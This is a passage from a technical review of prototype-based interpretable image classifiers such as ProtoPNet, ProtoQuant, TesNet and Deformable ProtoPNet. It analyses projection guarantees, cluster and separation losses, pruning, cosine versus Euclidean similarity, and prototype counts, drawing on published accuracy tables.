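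The separation loss is a better match for its condition, the one on wrong classes. That condition allows a prototype to move in proportion to its distance from the image, and the separation loss increases that distance. The loss measures the distance to the nearest wrong-class prototype, so if that distance is large, the other 1,989 are at least as far away.

For the correct class, the same proportionality works against the cluster loss, because the closer an image lies to its own prototypes, the less the theorem permits them to move. The extreme case is the training photograph whose patch replaces the prototype. The prototype moves the whole distance to that patch, but the theorem permits less than 42% of that distance for any δ. The condition therefore fails for this photograph unless the distance was already zero, even though projection raises the prototype's score on it to the maximum.

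Other training photographs of the class often fail the condition too. A photograph meets it for a given prototype only if the photograph's nearest patch is at least 2.4 times as far from the prototype as the replacement patch is, and at δ = 0.5 the factor is 4.4. If the cluster loss gathers the patches of a class evenly and tightly around a prototype, many of them will be too close for their photographs to meet the condition. Shrinking all the distances in the same proportion does not help, because the condition depends only on their ratio.

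### How loose the guarantee is

With ten prototypes per class, the required lead 2Δmax is 20 log((1+δ)(2−δ)). The product (1+δ)(2−δ) rises from 2 at δ = 0 to 2.25 at δ = 0.5, then falls back to 2 at δ = 1, so the required lead is always between 13.9 and 16.2 points. Under softmax, a lead of 13.9 points makes the leading class about a million times as probable as the other.

On the scoring sheet, the red-bellied woodpecker leads the red-cockaded woodpecker by 15.85 points. If the red-cockaded woodpecker is the runner-up, that lead appears to be enough for δ below 0.30 or above 0.70. However, Chen and colleagues took these totals from a finished network, in which the printed weights range from 1.046 to 1.180, while the theorem assumes weights of exactly 1 for a class's own prototypes. The printed weights average about 1.15 for the correct species and 1.07 for its rival. If the remaining rows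 are similar, weights of 1 would reduce the lead to about 12.8 points, which is too little for any δ. The guarantee therefore probably doesn't cover the paper's own example, even though the network classifies it with odds in the millions.

The network's weights at its first projection also differ from the theorem's: they are 1 and −0.5 instead of 1 and 0. This multiplies the lead of one class over another by 1.5, so the order of the classes stays the same.

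Something is clearly wrong with a bound that demands a lead of 13.9 points even when δ, and with it the permitted move, shrinks to nothing. A prototype that doesn't move can't change a score. The excess comes from the way the proof treats the two fractions. For the correct class, the left one is smallest when the prototype lands exactly on the image's patch, and the right one is smallest when it moves as far away as it can. Both cannot happen at once. A score falls only if the prototype ends up further from the image, and in that case the left fraction is greater than 1. The fall is then at most log(1+δ). By the same reasoning, a wrong-class score can rise by at most 2 log(1/(1−θ)), so a sufficient lead is

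$$m'\left[\log(1+\delta)+2\log\frac{1}{1-\theta}\right].$$

This version doesn't require the nearest patch to stay the same or limit the starting distance to √(1−δ). The table compares the two requirements for ten prototypes per class. It gives the permitted moves as percentages of the distance from the prototype to the image, ignoring the small term √ε.

| δ | Permitted move, correct class | Permitted move, wrong class | Lead required by the theorem | Lead required by the sharper count |
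|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.5% | 0.5% | 13.96 | 0.20 |
| 0.1 | 4.9% | 4.9% | 14.74 | 1.95 |
| 0.5 | 22.5% | 18.4% | 16.22 | 8.11 |
| 0.9 | 37.8% | 4.7% | 14.74 | 7.37 |

The sharper count never requires a lead of more than 8.1 points, and the woodpecker's estimated lead is 12.8. The limits on the moves are unchanged and are now the main obstacle. The theorem supports the qualitative claim that short moves are safe for confidently classified images, but it gives no estimate of how many images qualify. It also covers only a single projection. Refitting the last layer and further rounds of joint training can change decisions on their own.

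### What projection does to accuracy in practice

There are surprisingly few measurements of this effect. *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks* (2023) points out that ProtoPNet's code saves the network before and after it replaces the prototypes in each pass through the data, and stores the test accuracy each time. The main accuracy table of Chen and colleagues gives only one figure for each backbone. That figure already includes some recovered accuracy, since they found that refitting the last layer after projection raised accuracy again. The code also has no separate validation set and uses test accuracy to help decide when to stop training, which may inflate the reported results.

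*ProtoSolo* (2025), which presents a design that needs only one activated prototype for each decision, compares models with and without projection. Both ProtoPNet and ProtoSolo were more accurate without it. The paper concludes that projection is unnecessary because the training loss already ties prototypes to image features, and it notes that the displayed boxes cover more of the foreground without projection. But a box can cover the bird even when the prototype differs from every patch that could be displayed, so skipping projection improves accuracy but loses the exact correspondence between score and picture.

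### Removing prototypes with mixed neighbors

Projection guarantees that a prototype comes from a photograph of its own class, but the patch may still show sky or a branch. Chen and colleagues prune such prototypes. They treat a mixture of species among the nearest training patches as a sign that a prototype shows background, because these patches generally show the same part of the bird and come mostly from the prototype's own species.

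The pruning rule finds the κ training patches nearest to each prototype and deletes the prototype if fewer than τ of them belong to its class. *ProtoPNet ICW1*, a later version of the code, sets κ to 6 and τ to 3 by default and retrains the last layer for 100 iterations after pruning. One of the six neighbors is always the patch that the prototype was copied from, so the prototype is kept if at least two of the other five come from its class.

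The rule in effect checks whether separation worked. If many patches of other species lie close to a prototype, neither the separation loss nor the cross-entropy loss has pushed them away. But this can happen even when the prototype doesn't show background. Rymarczyk and colleagues found that around 30% of the prototypes the rule removed showed meaningful parts of the object. Two species of sparrow may have very similar eyes, for example, and the rule can then delete a legible eye prototype because it is not distinctive.

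In tests with several values of τ on both birds and cars, pruning lowered accuracy, and merging similar prototypes gave higher accuracy than pruning at every pruning rate compared. The pruning rule could remove at most 30% of the prototypes. In one network, with κ = 6 and the stricter τ = 5, it left 1,400 of 2,000. Pruning thus removes some prototypes that a birdwatcher would dismiss, but also some that a birdwatcher would accept.

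### Tying prototypes to a codebook instead

A recent design tries to keep prototypes close to the data throughout training, without a projection step. Janusz, Wróbel and colleagues (2026), in *ProtoQuant*, freeze a pretrained backbone and learn a codebook, a list of vectors that serve as prototypes for all classes. Each patch **z** is assigned to the code **c** with which it has the highest cosine similarity, and training minimizes

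$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{\mathbf{z}}\|\mathbf{z}-\mathbf{c}_{q(\mathbf{z})}\|_2^2,$$

where *N* is the number of patches and *q*(**z**) is the index of the assigned code. This is close to a cluster loss without class labels, except that every patch pulls on a code, whereas ProtoPNet uses only the best-matching patch of each image. There is no separation loss. A second training stage then fits a last layer with no negative weights.

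In ProtoPNet, training can lower the cluster loss by changing the backbone so that it maps different-looking patches to similar vectors. That can't happen here because the backbone is frozen and only the codes can change.

Janusz and colleagues describe their prototypes as grounded in the training data, but this is a weaker property than projection provides. For a fixed assignment of patches to codes, the loss is lowest when each code is the average of its patches, which is generally not a real patch. They illustrate each code with the training patches nearest to it, so the pictures only approximate the code, as in ProtoPNet before projection. The class total is still an exact weighted sum of scores, but each score comes from a softmax over the whole codebook and therefore also depends on how well all the other codes match the patch.

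ProtoQuant is nearly as accurate as the ordinary network. On the bird photographs, it reached 87.6% with a ConvNeXt-Tiny backbone, compared with 88.4% for the ordinary network, and both reached 86.9% with DeiT-Small. On ImageNet with a ResNet-50 backbone, it reached 77.9%, compared with 80.9%. Increasing the codebook beyond a few thousand codes hardly changed accuracy, which was 87.7% with 4,000 codes and 87.4% with 128,000.

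The number of codes behind each class matters more to someone who wants to check a decision. One version of the network was 87.8% accurate with all 3,000 codes. When Janusz and colleagues kept only the ten codes with the largest weights for each class, accuracy fell to 67.2%, so an explanation that lists the top ten omits much of what the network uses. Further tuning raised the pruned network's accuracy to 86.1%, still with ten codes per class.

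ProtoQuant's codes are less affected than ProtoPNet's prototypes by changes to the image outside the region they mark. In a test that made such changes, activation dropped by 23.7% in ProtoPNet, compared with 6.8% in ProtoQuant with ConvNeXt-Tiny and 0.07% with DeiT-Small. Differences between backbones account for some of this gap, and the drop was 3.4% in TesNet, an older design. The codes are not much more consistent in what they represent. On average, 47% of the ten patches most similar to a code showed the same annotated bird part, against 46% for ProtoPNet on the test images.

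### What a person can check after projection

After projection, a reader can trace every score on the scoring sheet to a pair of patches from real photographs, and the class total is only the weighted sum of these scores. A reader who disagrees with one comparison can subtract its weighted score from the total and see whether the decision would have changed.

Each squared distance can be broken down further into a sum of *D* squared differences, one for each number in the patch vector. This breakdown doesn't give a person a useful explanation, because the numbers have no names. A reader can verify that two patches are close in latent space, and even see which numbers differ most, without learning what visible feature made them close.

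The picture shown for a prototype also depends on a choice that doesn't affect the model's calculation. *Sanity checks and improvements for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification* (2023) explains that ProtoPNet draws its box from the whole similarity map, whereas ProtoTree, a related design that arranges prototypes in a decision tree, first sets every cell except the best match to zero. The two methods can draw different boxes for the same vector, so projection makes the prototype's vector equal to that of a real patch but doesn't determine the exact outline shown to the reader.

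The cluster and separation losses depend only on distances and class labels, not on what a person would see. Joint training can therefore make a cluster tight, and the projection step short, by training the backbone to map patches that look obviously different close together. Showing more examples may help a reader notice this. ProtoConcept, one of the later designs listed in *This Looks Better than That*, illustrates each prototype with all the image patches within a certain radius instead of only the nearest one. If all of those patches show a red crown, the reader has more reason to think that the crown matters, but this could still be wrong if the patches also share a shape or a background.

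## Tuning experiments: loss weights, distance measure, accuracy and prototype count

The mathematics shows what the cluster and separation losses should do to prototypes, but measuring how much either loss matters in a finished network requires training runs. In the original accuracy comparison for ProtoPNet, Chen and colleagues trained six backbones on cropped photographs from CUB-200-2011, with and without prototypes, using the same enlarged training set for both. The table gives their average test accuracy over three runs.

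| Backbone | ProtoPNet | Ordinary network | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 76.1% | 74.6% | +1.5 |
| VGG-19 | 78.0% | 75.1% | +2.9 |
| ResNet-34 | 79.2% | 82.3% | −3.1 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.0% | 81.5% | −3.5 |
| DenseNet-121 | 80.2% | 80.5% | −0.3 |
| DenseNet-161 | 80.1% | 82.2% | −2.1 |

Accuracy varied by only a few tenths of a point between runs of the same network, so all of these gaps except the one for DenseNet-121 are probably real. Prototypes raised accuracy for both VGG networks and lowered it for both ResNets, with an average loss of 0.8 points. Cropping had a larger effect. ProtoPNet's accuracy was 4.4 to 5.8 points lower on uncropped photographs, at 72.7% with VGG-19, 74.4% with DenseNet-121 and 75.7% with DenseNet-161. Adding up the class totals of three ProtoPNets raised accuracy on cropped photographs to 84.8%, but a reader then has three sets of scores to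 check.

This comparison can't isolate the effect of the two losses, because ProtoPNet also has extra layers, a different way of scoring and a three-stage training procedure. Any of these could explain the gain with VGG or the drop with ResNet.

### Training without one of the losses

Few published experiments train the same network with and without one of the losses, and the most direct one is on text classification. In *This Reads Like That*, Fanconi, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2023) adapted ProtoPNet to classify film reviews as positive or negative. A pretrained language model, BERT, turns each review into a single vector, which the network compares with ten prototypes per class. The training loss includes the cluster and separation losses and three other terms. The researchers removed one term at a time, then deleted the one, two or three most important prototypes to see how heavily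 the network relied on them.

| Loss removed | Accuracy with all prototypes | Without the top one | Without the top two | Without the top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.46% | 80.16% | 62.15% | 27.89% |
| Cluster loss | 82.56% | 58.03% | 38.91% | 29.61% |
| Separation loss | 83.37% | 66.94% | 40.11% | 23.10% |

Neither loss improved accuracy. The network without the separation loss scored 0.9 points higher, but this gain may be due to chance, since the 95% confidence interval for a nearly identical model runs from 81.0% to 84.3%.

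The losses changed how the network used its prototypes. Without the cluster loss, deleting one prototype caused a 24.5-point drop, compared with 2.3 points under the full loss. The network without the cluster loss therefore seems to have relied on few prototypes, although Fanconi and colleagues conclude that it may rely on many. The full loss may have spread the evidence over several prototypes, or it may have produced near-copies, so that a second prototype could replace the deleted one. The deletion test can't distinguish between these explanations.

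The language model was frozen, so the two losses could not rearrange its latent space, whereas in ProtoPNet they also change the backbone. ProtoPNet also selects the best-matching patch of an image, and a film review has no patches. The result therefore applies only partly to bird photographs.

Other ablations test losses with the same names in quite different models. *Learning from Limited Multi-Phase CT* (2025) presents a model that predicts the return of liver cancer from CT scans. Removing its separation loss lowered the area under the precision-recall curve, which reflects how well a model finds true cases without raising false alarms, by 10.9%, compared with 6.8% to 10% for removing any of the three other auxiliary losses. In *A Self-Explainable Deep Architecture for Security Applications* (2026), removing a cluster loss made explanations less faithful to the model's decisions on several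 datasets, and so did removing either of two terms that keep explanations short and clear-cut.

For images, the experiment closest to an ablation is in *ProtoPFormer* (2022), which uses vision transformers, networks that process an image as a sequence of patches. *ProtoPFormer* replaces the cluster and separation losses with a term that concentrates each prototype on one region. It also adds prototypes for the whole object and skips projection, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of removing the losses. The table shows average accuracy on the bird photographs over six runs.

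| Backbone | Ordinary network | ProtoPNet | ProtoPFormer |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-Ti | 80.57% | 81.36% | 82.26% |
| DeiT-S | 84.28% | 84.04% | 84.85% |
| CaiT-XXS-24 | 83.95% | 84.02% | 84.79% |

ProtoPFormer uses neither loss, yet it was 0.8 to 0.9 points more accurate than ProtoPNet with every backbone. A prototype network can therefore be accurate without them. We can't tell from this comparison whether the losses lowered ProtoPNet's accuracy, because ProtoPFormer also skips projection, which could explain the whole difference. *ProtoPFormer* reports that projection lowers accuracy with these backbones.

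Many researchers tune the loss weights, but usually to find one good network. In *Evaluating Post-hoc Interpretability with Intrinsic Interpretability* (2023), for example, Amorim, Abreu and colleagues searched over both loss weights and the number of prototypes to prepare ProtoPNets for images of lymph node tissue. They wanted accurate networks whose heat maps they could compare with saliency maps. Such a search produces the runs needed to plot accuracy against each loss weight, but researchers rarely publish that plot.

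### Cosine similarity in place of Euclidean distance

In the largest tuning study of this family of networks, *Cosine Similarity is Almost All You Need (for Prototypical-Part Models)*, Moffett, Willard and colleagues found that the distance measure matters a great deal. They replaced ProtoPNet's Euclidean distance with cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors. It is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles, whatever their lengths.

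*This Looks Better than That*, the 2024 preprint of this work, compared the two measures by Bayesian search. After each training run, a simple statistical model estimates how accurate the network would be with other settings, and the search next tries settings whose estimates are high or uncertain. The search for each backbone was given 12 days of computing on a single graphics processor. The preprint set aside 10% of the training photographs for choosing among the networks, to avoid using the test set for this.

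In the main comparison of distance measures, the cluster weight came from a normal distribution centered on 1.0 in magnitude and the separation weight from one centered on 0.1. The learning rate, length of training and size of the latent space also varied. The table gives the test accuracy of the network that did best on the validation images, with the number of distinct prototypes in brackets. The "normalized" column uses Euclidean distance after scaling every vector to length 1. All photographs are uncropped.

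| Dataset and backbone | Euclidean | Normalized Euclidean | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, DenseNet-161 | 69.2% (1,983) | 77.8% (713) | 78.6% (1,062) |
| Birds, ResNet-50 | 84.5% (1,682) | 85.8% (1,555) | 86.5% (829) |
| Birds, VGG-19 | 69.2% (2,134) | 67.3% (2,134) | 73.4% (809) |
| Dogs, DenseNet-161 | 81.5% (1,390) | 85.2% (1,381) | 86.3% (571) |
| Dogs, ResNet-50 | 83.5% (507) | 83.7% (1,224) | 84.7% (661) |
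| Dogs, VGG-19 | 72.0% (1,521) | 75.0% (1,617) | 75.2% (1,057) |

Cosine similarity gave higher accuracy in all six settings and left fewer prototypes in five of them. ResNet-50's high accuracy on birds is due in large part to its pretraining on iNaturalist, a collection of wildlife photographs, whereas the other backbones were pretrained on ImageNet.

Moffett and colleagues repeated the comparison with four other designs descended from ProtoPNet. Across all five designs, three backbones and two datasets, cosine similarity was more accurate than Euclidean distance in 29 of 30 comparisons, and Euclidean distance led by 0.1 points in the other. Some of the Euclidean networks clearly failed to train. For example, one version of Deformable ProtoPNet reached 10.4% accuracy on dogs, compared with 83.9% with cosine similarity. Deformable ProtoPNet was designed for cosine similarity, so this gap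 is weak evidence about Euclidean distance in general.

With each of the six backbones tested in the preprint, cosine networks trained with the first settings tried beat the best Euclidean network of the whole search. This suggests that cosine similarity doesn't win just because the search found better settings for it. Fanconi and colleagues found the same pattern in text. Plain cosine similarity beat plain Euclidean distance by 1.3 to 7.4 points with all four frozen language models on both datasets.

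### How much of the gain comes from the distance measure

The rise from 69.2% to 78.6% with DenseNet-161 probably overstates the advantage of cosine similarity. Chen and colleagues reached 75.7% in 2019 with the same backbone, Euclidean distance and uncropped photographs, and 72.7% with VGG-19. Cosine similarity improved on those figures, which may be slightly inflated, by 2.9 points with DenseNet-161 and only 0.7 with VGG-19.

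Shorter training explains some of the weakness of the newer Euclidean networks. According to the *Appendix for Cosine Similarity is Almost All You Need (for Prototypical-Part Models)*, one pass through the data was effectively a tenth as long as in the original ProtoPNet, because the training program altered photographs as it ran instead of adding many altered copies to the training set beforehand. The appendix says the original's longer schedule probably helped Euclidean ProtoPNets reach reasonable accuracy. The tuning search could lengthen training, but only within its computing budget. The newer networks also had 10% fewer training photographs.

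The losses also appear to differ from the 2019 losses. The appendix treats a high cluster value as good and centers its search on a negative cluster weight, which makes sense only if the losses use similarity scores instead of squared distances. If the Euclidean networks applied the cluster loss to the logarithmic similarity score, the loss no longer pulled strongly on distant prototypes, which may have put Euclidean distance at a disadvantage in the experiment.

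A separate search also varied the number of prototypes per class from 1 to 16 and the number of added layers from 0 to 2. On dogs, cosine similarity's lead over Euclidean distance shrank to 1.3 points with DenseNet-161, 0.5 with ResNet-50 and 1.2 with VGG-19. On the faulty public copy of Stanford Cars, the lead ranged from 2.3 to 12.4 points. Cosine similarity is the better default, especially when computing time is limited, but its advantage over a well-tuned Euclidean network is uncertain.

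This second search drew the separation weight from a normal distribution with mean 0.08 and standard deviation 0.1, about a fifth of which lies below zero. A negative weight reverses the loss, so that it pulls images towards prototypes of other classes. Because the search allowed a strong, absent or reversed separation loss, it could also have served as an ablation of that loss, but the appendix reports only the best networks and not how accuracy varied with the weight.

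### What normalization changes in the two losses

For two vectors **u** and **v** of length 1, separated by an angle θ,

$$\|\mathbf{u}-\mathbf{v}\|_2^2 = 2-2\cos\theta .$$

Normalized Euclidean distance and cosine similarity always agree on which patch is nearest to a prototype and differ only in how the score rises as the angle shrinks. The normalized Euclidean score uses ProtoPNet's logarithm, which rises steeply for very close matches, while the cosine rises smoothly to 1. With VGG-19 on birds, normalization alone did not help, and the 6.1-point difference between the two measures must come from the shape of the score or from chance in the search.

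Normalization prevents the network from reducing the cluster loss just by shrinking its vectors. Suppose a patch lies at squared distance 0.5 from its own prototype and 0.8 from the nearest prototype of another class. With the usual weights, the cluster and separation losses add 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.08 × 0.8 = 0.336 to the total. If the network halves all its vectors, the squared distances fall to a quarter and this contribution drops to 0.084. Every prototype still has the same nearest patch, so the arrangement is no better. Halving the vectors leaves all angles unchanged, so it does not lower a loss based on angles.

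The separation loss is now bounded, because the squared distance between two vectors of length 1 is at most 4. At a weight of 0.08, it can lower the total loss by at most 0.32, compared with about 10 in the original design. Prototypes can no longer drift outward indefinitely, because only their direction matters.

The separation loss also pushes only weakly at close range, and cosine similarity does not correct this. For a prototype of length 1, the gradient of the cosine has length sin θ, where θ is the angle between the patch and the prototype. The push is strongest at 90 degrees, has 17% of that strength at 10 degrees, and is zero when a patch and a prototype of the wrong class point in the same direction.

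The cross-entropy loss has to make up for this, and it stays active for longer with cosine similarity. A cosine score cannot exceed 1, whereas a single comparison on the woodpecker's scoring sheet scored 6.5 under Euclidean distance. Suppose an image has a similarity of 0.9 to all ten prototypes of its own species and 0.6 to every other prototype. With last-layer weights of 1 and −0.5, the correct species leads each rival by 1.5 × (9 − 6) = 4.5 points. With 199 rivals, its probability is only 31%. The cross-entropy loss therefore still pushes the prototypes of different species apart when, with logarithmic scores, it might already have faded.

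### Clusters at the first projection

The appendix examines why normalization helps by comparing the two losses just before prototypes are first replaced by real patches. The cluster value is the similarity between images and their best-matching prototype of the correct class, and the separation value is the similarity to their best match from any other class. If the cluster value divided by the separation value is above 1, images are generally closer to prototypes of their own class.

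Cosine networks had ratios close to 1.0 at every learning rate and latent-space size tested. Euclidean networks often fell between 0.5 and 0.7, so the best-matching prototype typically belonged to a wrong class. Normalized Euclidean networks varied widely and sometimes beat the cosine networks, but not with VGG-19, the backbone where normalization also failed to raise accuracy on birds. According to the appendix, the ratio at first projection predicts final accuracy.

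The ratio is a doubtful way to compare distance measures because it depends on the scale of the score. Suppose all vectors have length 1, and an image is at squared distance 0.4 from its own prototype and 0.1 from a wrong one. The cosine similarities are 0.80 and 0.95, which gives a ratio of 0.84. The logarithmic scores for the same distances are 1.25 and 2.40, which gives 0.52. Part of the difference between the measures is therefore an artifact of scale. A ratio of 1.0 still indicates weak separation, because the best prototype of the correct species matches no better than the best of all the others. Separation was incomplete at this stage even in the cosine networks.

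The appendix also reports more dimensional collapse in the Euclidean networks, a condition in which the numbers in a latent vector are so strongly correlated that the vectors vary mainly along a few directions. A singular value decomposition ranks directions by how much the vectors vary along them. As these directions were added to the classifier one at a time, the accuracy of Euclidean networks rose quickly and levelled off early, while that of cosine networks continued to improve. Normalization reduced the collapse with DenseNet-161 and ResNet-50 but not with VGG-19.

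Dimensional collapse is a plausible cause of lower accuracy, because a latent space with fewer usable directions has less room to keep 200 species apart. But the evidence is a correlation across a handful of networks, and poor training could produce both the collapse and the errors.

### Why cosine networks end up with fewer prototypes

The numbers in brackets in the accuracy table are the counts of distinct prototypes after training. Projection often assigns several prototypes of a class to the same training patch, which makes them identical, so the number chosen at the start is only an upper limit. The appendix reports how many distinct prototypes remained in the most accurate tenth of ProtoPNets trained on uncropped bird images.

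| Backbone | Surviving with Euclidean distance | Surviving with cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-161 | 64.8% | 28.9% |
| ResNet-50 | 63.3% | 29.1% |
| VGG-19 | 81.8% | 39.0% |

Most prototypes in the cosine networks were therefore duplicates, which makes decisions easier for a person to check. Identical prototypes always have identical scores, so a scoring sheet can combine them into one row by adding their weights, without changing the class total. The cosine network with DenseNet-161 had about five different prototypes per species to inspect, compared with almost ten in the Euclidean one.

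The same merging is also prototype collapse, which the original losses do nothing to prevent. If a species ends up with five prototypes, five may be enough, or the network may have lost a useful wing prototype when it merged with a second copy of the head. The count alone doesn't show which happened. It also includes duplicates that are not exact, so two prototypes copied from the heads of two different cardinals count as two. Orthogonality losses, which push the prototypes of a class in different directions, are meant to prevent both kinds of duplication.

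Papers published before this study usually report the number of prototypes a network starts with. ST-ProtoPNet, a later design with two sets of prototypes, achieved its best results with 40 prototypes per class, or 8,000 on the bird photographs. Moffett and colleagues did not expect that many distinct prototypes to remain, and had to estimate the actual numbers from their own networks.

### Other prototype formulations

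Distance and angle are not the only options. *An Overview of Prototype Formulations for Interpretable Deep Learning* (2024) compares both with two probabilistic formulations. A Gaussian prototype scores a patch by the height of a bell curve centered on the prototype in ordinary Euclidean space. Li, Rudolf and colleagues, in *HyperPG*, place the bell curve over cosine similarities instead, so that the score is proportional to

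$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{(\cos\theta-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

The spread σ determines how much variation a prototype allows. A prototype for a bill that looks the same in every photograph could have a small σ, and one for a wing that appears folded or open could have a large σ. The original cluster loss instead penalizes a given distance equally for every prototype.

If the mean μ is below 1, the best-matching patches lie at a fixed angle from the prototype, and a patch identical to the prototype scores lower. Projection would then be harder to interpret, because the photograph shown for the prototype would no longer be an example of its best match.

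KMEx uses neither loss. It takes a trained network and uses k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, to find prototypes among its latent vectors. K-means minimizes the squared distance from each vector to the nearest cluster center, which is what the cluster loss does for a fixed latent space. But KMEx does not change the backbone, so it can only find clusters that ordinary training has already produced. ProtoQuant's codebook works on a similar principle and loses little accuracy. Its results and ProtoPFormer's suggest that accuracy does not depend on the two losses, so they have to be justified by the quality of the prototypes.

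### How many prototypes a class needs

Accuracy changes little with the number of prototypes per class within the ranges researchers have tried. In *ProtoPFormer*, going from 5 to 20 part prototypes per class raised accuracy on birds from 81.79% to 82.38% with DeiT-Ti and from 84.39% to 85.16% with DeiT-S. The extra prototypes tended to resemble one another. *What Do You See in Common?* (2024), which arranges bird species in an evolutionary tree and uses different losses, reached 70.0% with 10 prototypes per branch, 70.9% with 15 and 70.0% with 20.

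Fewer prototypes can be enough. *Concept-level Debugging of Part-Prototype Networks* (2022) used only two per class for its bird and COVID images because more brought no benefit. *Interpretable Affordance Detection on 3D Point Clouds with Probabilistic Prototypes* (2025) tested a model that marks which parts of an object a person could grasp or sit on. The model worked best with three prototypes per class, when its average overlap with the correct regions was 21.5%, compared with 20.4% for one prototype and 17.3% for ten.

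High accuracy with few prototypes does not guarantee a readable explanation. *The Effects of Low Prototype Counts on ML Model Interpretability and Similarity* describes a TesNet that reached about 88% accuracy on part of ImageNet with only seven prototypes, although the prototypes looked very different from the image regions they matched. A classifier can be accurate as long as each image is closer to the right prototype than to the wrong ones, even if it is far from all of them. The cluster loss penalizes the distance to the right prototype, which is a reason to keep it even when it doesn't improve accuracy.

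Networks of similar accuracy can differ greatly in their prototypes, so tuning can improve the prototypes with little loss of accuracy. *This Looks Better than That* repeated its search to optimize both accuracy and a prototype score. The score averages three measures: sparsity, which for ProtoPNet is the number of classes divided by the number of distinct prototypes; consistency, which is high if a prototype always marks the same part of the bird; and stability under small changes to the image. With ResNet-50, the prototype score rose from 67.6 to 81.4 while accuracy fell from 86.4% to 86.2%. The score rose by 13.6 points with DenseNet-161 and 13.0 points with VGG-19, while accuracy fell by 1.5 and 0.6 points respectively.

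A higher score is partly due to having fewer prototypes. Cutting the number of distinct prototypes per class from 5 to 2.5 raises sparsity from 20 to 40, which adds 6.7 points to the average even if the remaining prototypes are no clearer. According to the appendix, sparsity varied more between networks than the other two measures and improved strongly in the joint search. In a separate user study, Moffett and colleagues found that people judged matches from cosine networks to be more similar than those from Euclidean networks by a ratio of 3 to 2.

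The joint search varied the loss weights, learning rate, training schedule and number of prototypes together. It found better prototypes at almost the same accuracy, but it can't show how much of the improvement came from the cluster or separation weight. When training a new network, it helps to tune both weights against a measure of prototype quality, because accuracy alone gives little indication of which values are better.

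## Redesigned losses that make prototypes of one class differ

One close match per image is enough to keep the cluster loss low, so all ten prototypes of a species can show the same patch of head. *Interpretable Image Recognition by Constructing Transparent Embedding Space* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2021) includes a similar case, in which a ProtoPNet gave a photograph of a European goldfinch 33.2 points for the correct species. The three prototypes that contributed most, with 5.3, 5.1 and 4.6 points, all showed the wing. A reader who checks all three sees the same observation repeated and learns nothing about the bird's red face.

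Some later designs penalize duplicates during training. Others restrict the prototypes so that exact duplicates cannot occur.

### Penalties on similar prototypes

TesNet, the design that Wang and colleagues proposed, adds a penalty that is lowest when the prototypes of a class are orthogonal, meaning at right angles to one another in latent space. TesNet scales every prototype to length 1 and keeps versions of the cluster and separation losses based on cosines. If the rows of the matrix **B**_c are the prototypes of class *c*, the penalty is

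$$L_{\text{orth}}=\sum_{c}\big\|\mathbf{B}_c\mathbf{B}_c^{\top}-\mathbf{I}\big\|_F^2=\sum_{c}\sum_{j\neq k}\cos^2\theta_{jk},$$

where **I** is the identity matrix, ‖·‖²_F adds up the squares of all entries, and θ_jk is the angle between prototypes *j* and *k*. In words: for every pair of prototypes in a class, square the cosine of the angle between them, and add up the results. Ten identical prototypes contribute 90 to the sum, and ten orthogonal ones contribute nothing.

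Like the separation loss, this penalty pushes only weakly on prototypes that are close together. The push is proportional to sin 2θ, where θ is the angle between two prototypes, so it is strongest at 45 degrees and zero when they coincide. The penalty can therefore keep different prototypes apart but cannot separate two that have already merged.

The push is also weak, because Wang and colleagues gave the penalty a weight of 0.0001, compared with 0.8 for the cluster term. Each bird species supplies about one in 200 training images. If all of a species' images pull the same prototype towards patches 45 degrees away, that pull is about 14 times as strong as the push from another prototype at the same angle.

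On Stanford Cars, the penalty lowered accuracy by 0.8 to 1.0 points with three backbones and raised it by 0.2 to 0.6 points with three others. Wang and colleagues also added a loss that pushes the subspaces of different classes apart, where a class's subspace is the set of all linear combinations of its prototypes. When the prototypes within each class are orthogonal, this loss reduces the squared cosines between prototypes of different classes, so it works like a separation loss that compares prototypes with each other instead of with images. Adding this loss raised accuracy on Stanford Cars with all six backbones, by 0.1 to 2.2 points.

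In TesNet's plots for the bird photographs, the prototypes were already largely uncorrelated without the orthogonality penalty, and slightly more so with it. ProtoPNet's prototypes were clearly correlated, partly because its patch vectors contain no negative numbers, so no two of them can be more than 90 degrees apart. Judging by these plots, the penalty accounts for only a small part of the variety among TesNet's prototypes.

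*Deformable ProtoPNet* (Donnelly, Barnett and Chen, 2021) applied the penalty to parts of prototypes. Each prototype has four or nine parts, which can shift relative to one another to follow a bird's pose. Without a penalty, parts of the same prototype often became duplicates. The penalty compares all parts of all prototypes of a class, so a class with ten prototypes of four parts each has 40 vectors to compare.

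They also added an angular margin, which makes classification harder during training. If a wrong-class prototype is at an angle θ from its best match in the image, the network computes its similarity as

$$\cos\big(\max(\theta-0.1,\,0)\big),$$

with angles in radians, so the prototype looks about 6 degrees closer than it is. In the earlier example of an image with cosine similarities of 0.9 to its own species' prototypes and 0.6 to all others, the margin raises 0.6 to 0.68, and the probability of the correct species drops from 31% to 12.5%. The cross-entropy loss then pushes harder to separate the classes. Donnelly and colleagues tested both changes on uncropped bird photographs with a ResNet-50 backbone.

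| Angular margin | Weight of orthogonality penalty | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 86.1% |
| 0 | 0.1 | 85.2% |
| 0.1 | 0 | 86.4% |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 86.4% |

The orthogonality penalty lowered accuracy by 0.9 points, but only when used without the margin. The experiment measured only accuracy, so it doesn't show whether the penalty removed the duplicate prototypes.

A penalty on distance can be stronger at close range. Jose, Chiam and colleagues (2026), in *ProtoPointNet*, classify how a patient's upper and lower teeth meet, using 3D scans from about 140 training patients and four prototypes per class. For each pair of prototypes in a class, they add

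$$\max\big(0,\;0.3-\|\mathbf{p}_j-\mathbf{p}_k\|_2\big).$$

This term pushes the two prototypes apart with constant force until they are 0.3 apart. The prototypes have length 1, so a distance of 0.3 corresponds to an angle of only 17 degrees and a cosine similarity of 0.955. Two prototypes this similar could easily match the same tooth. Jose and colleagues also added a margin to the separation loss and weighted it three times as heavily as the cluster loss, whereas the original weights it a tenth as heavily.

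### Prototypes near the class boundary and far from it

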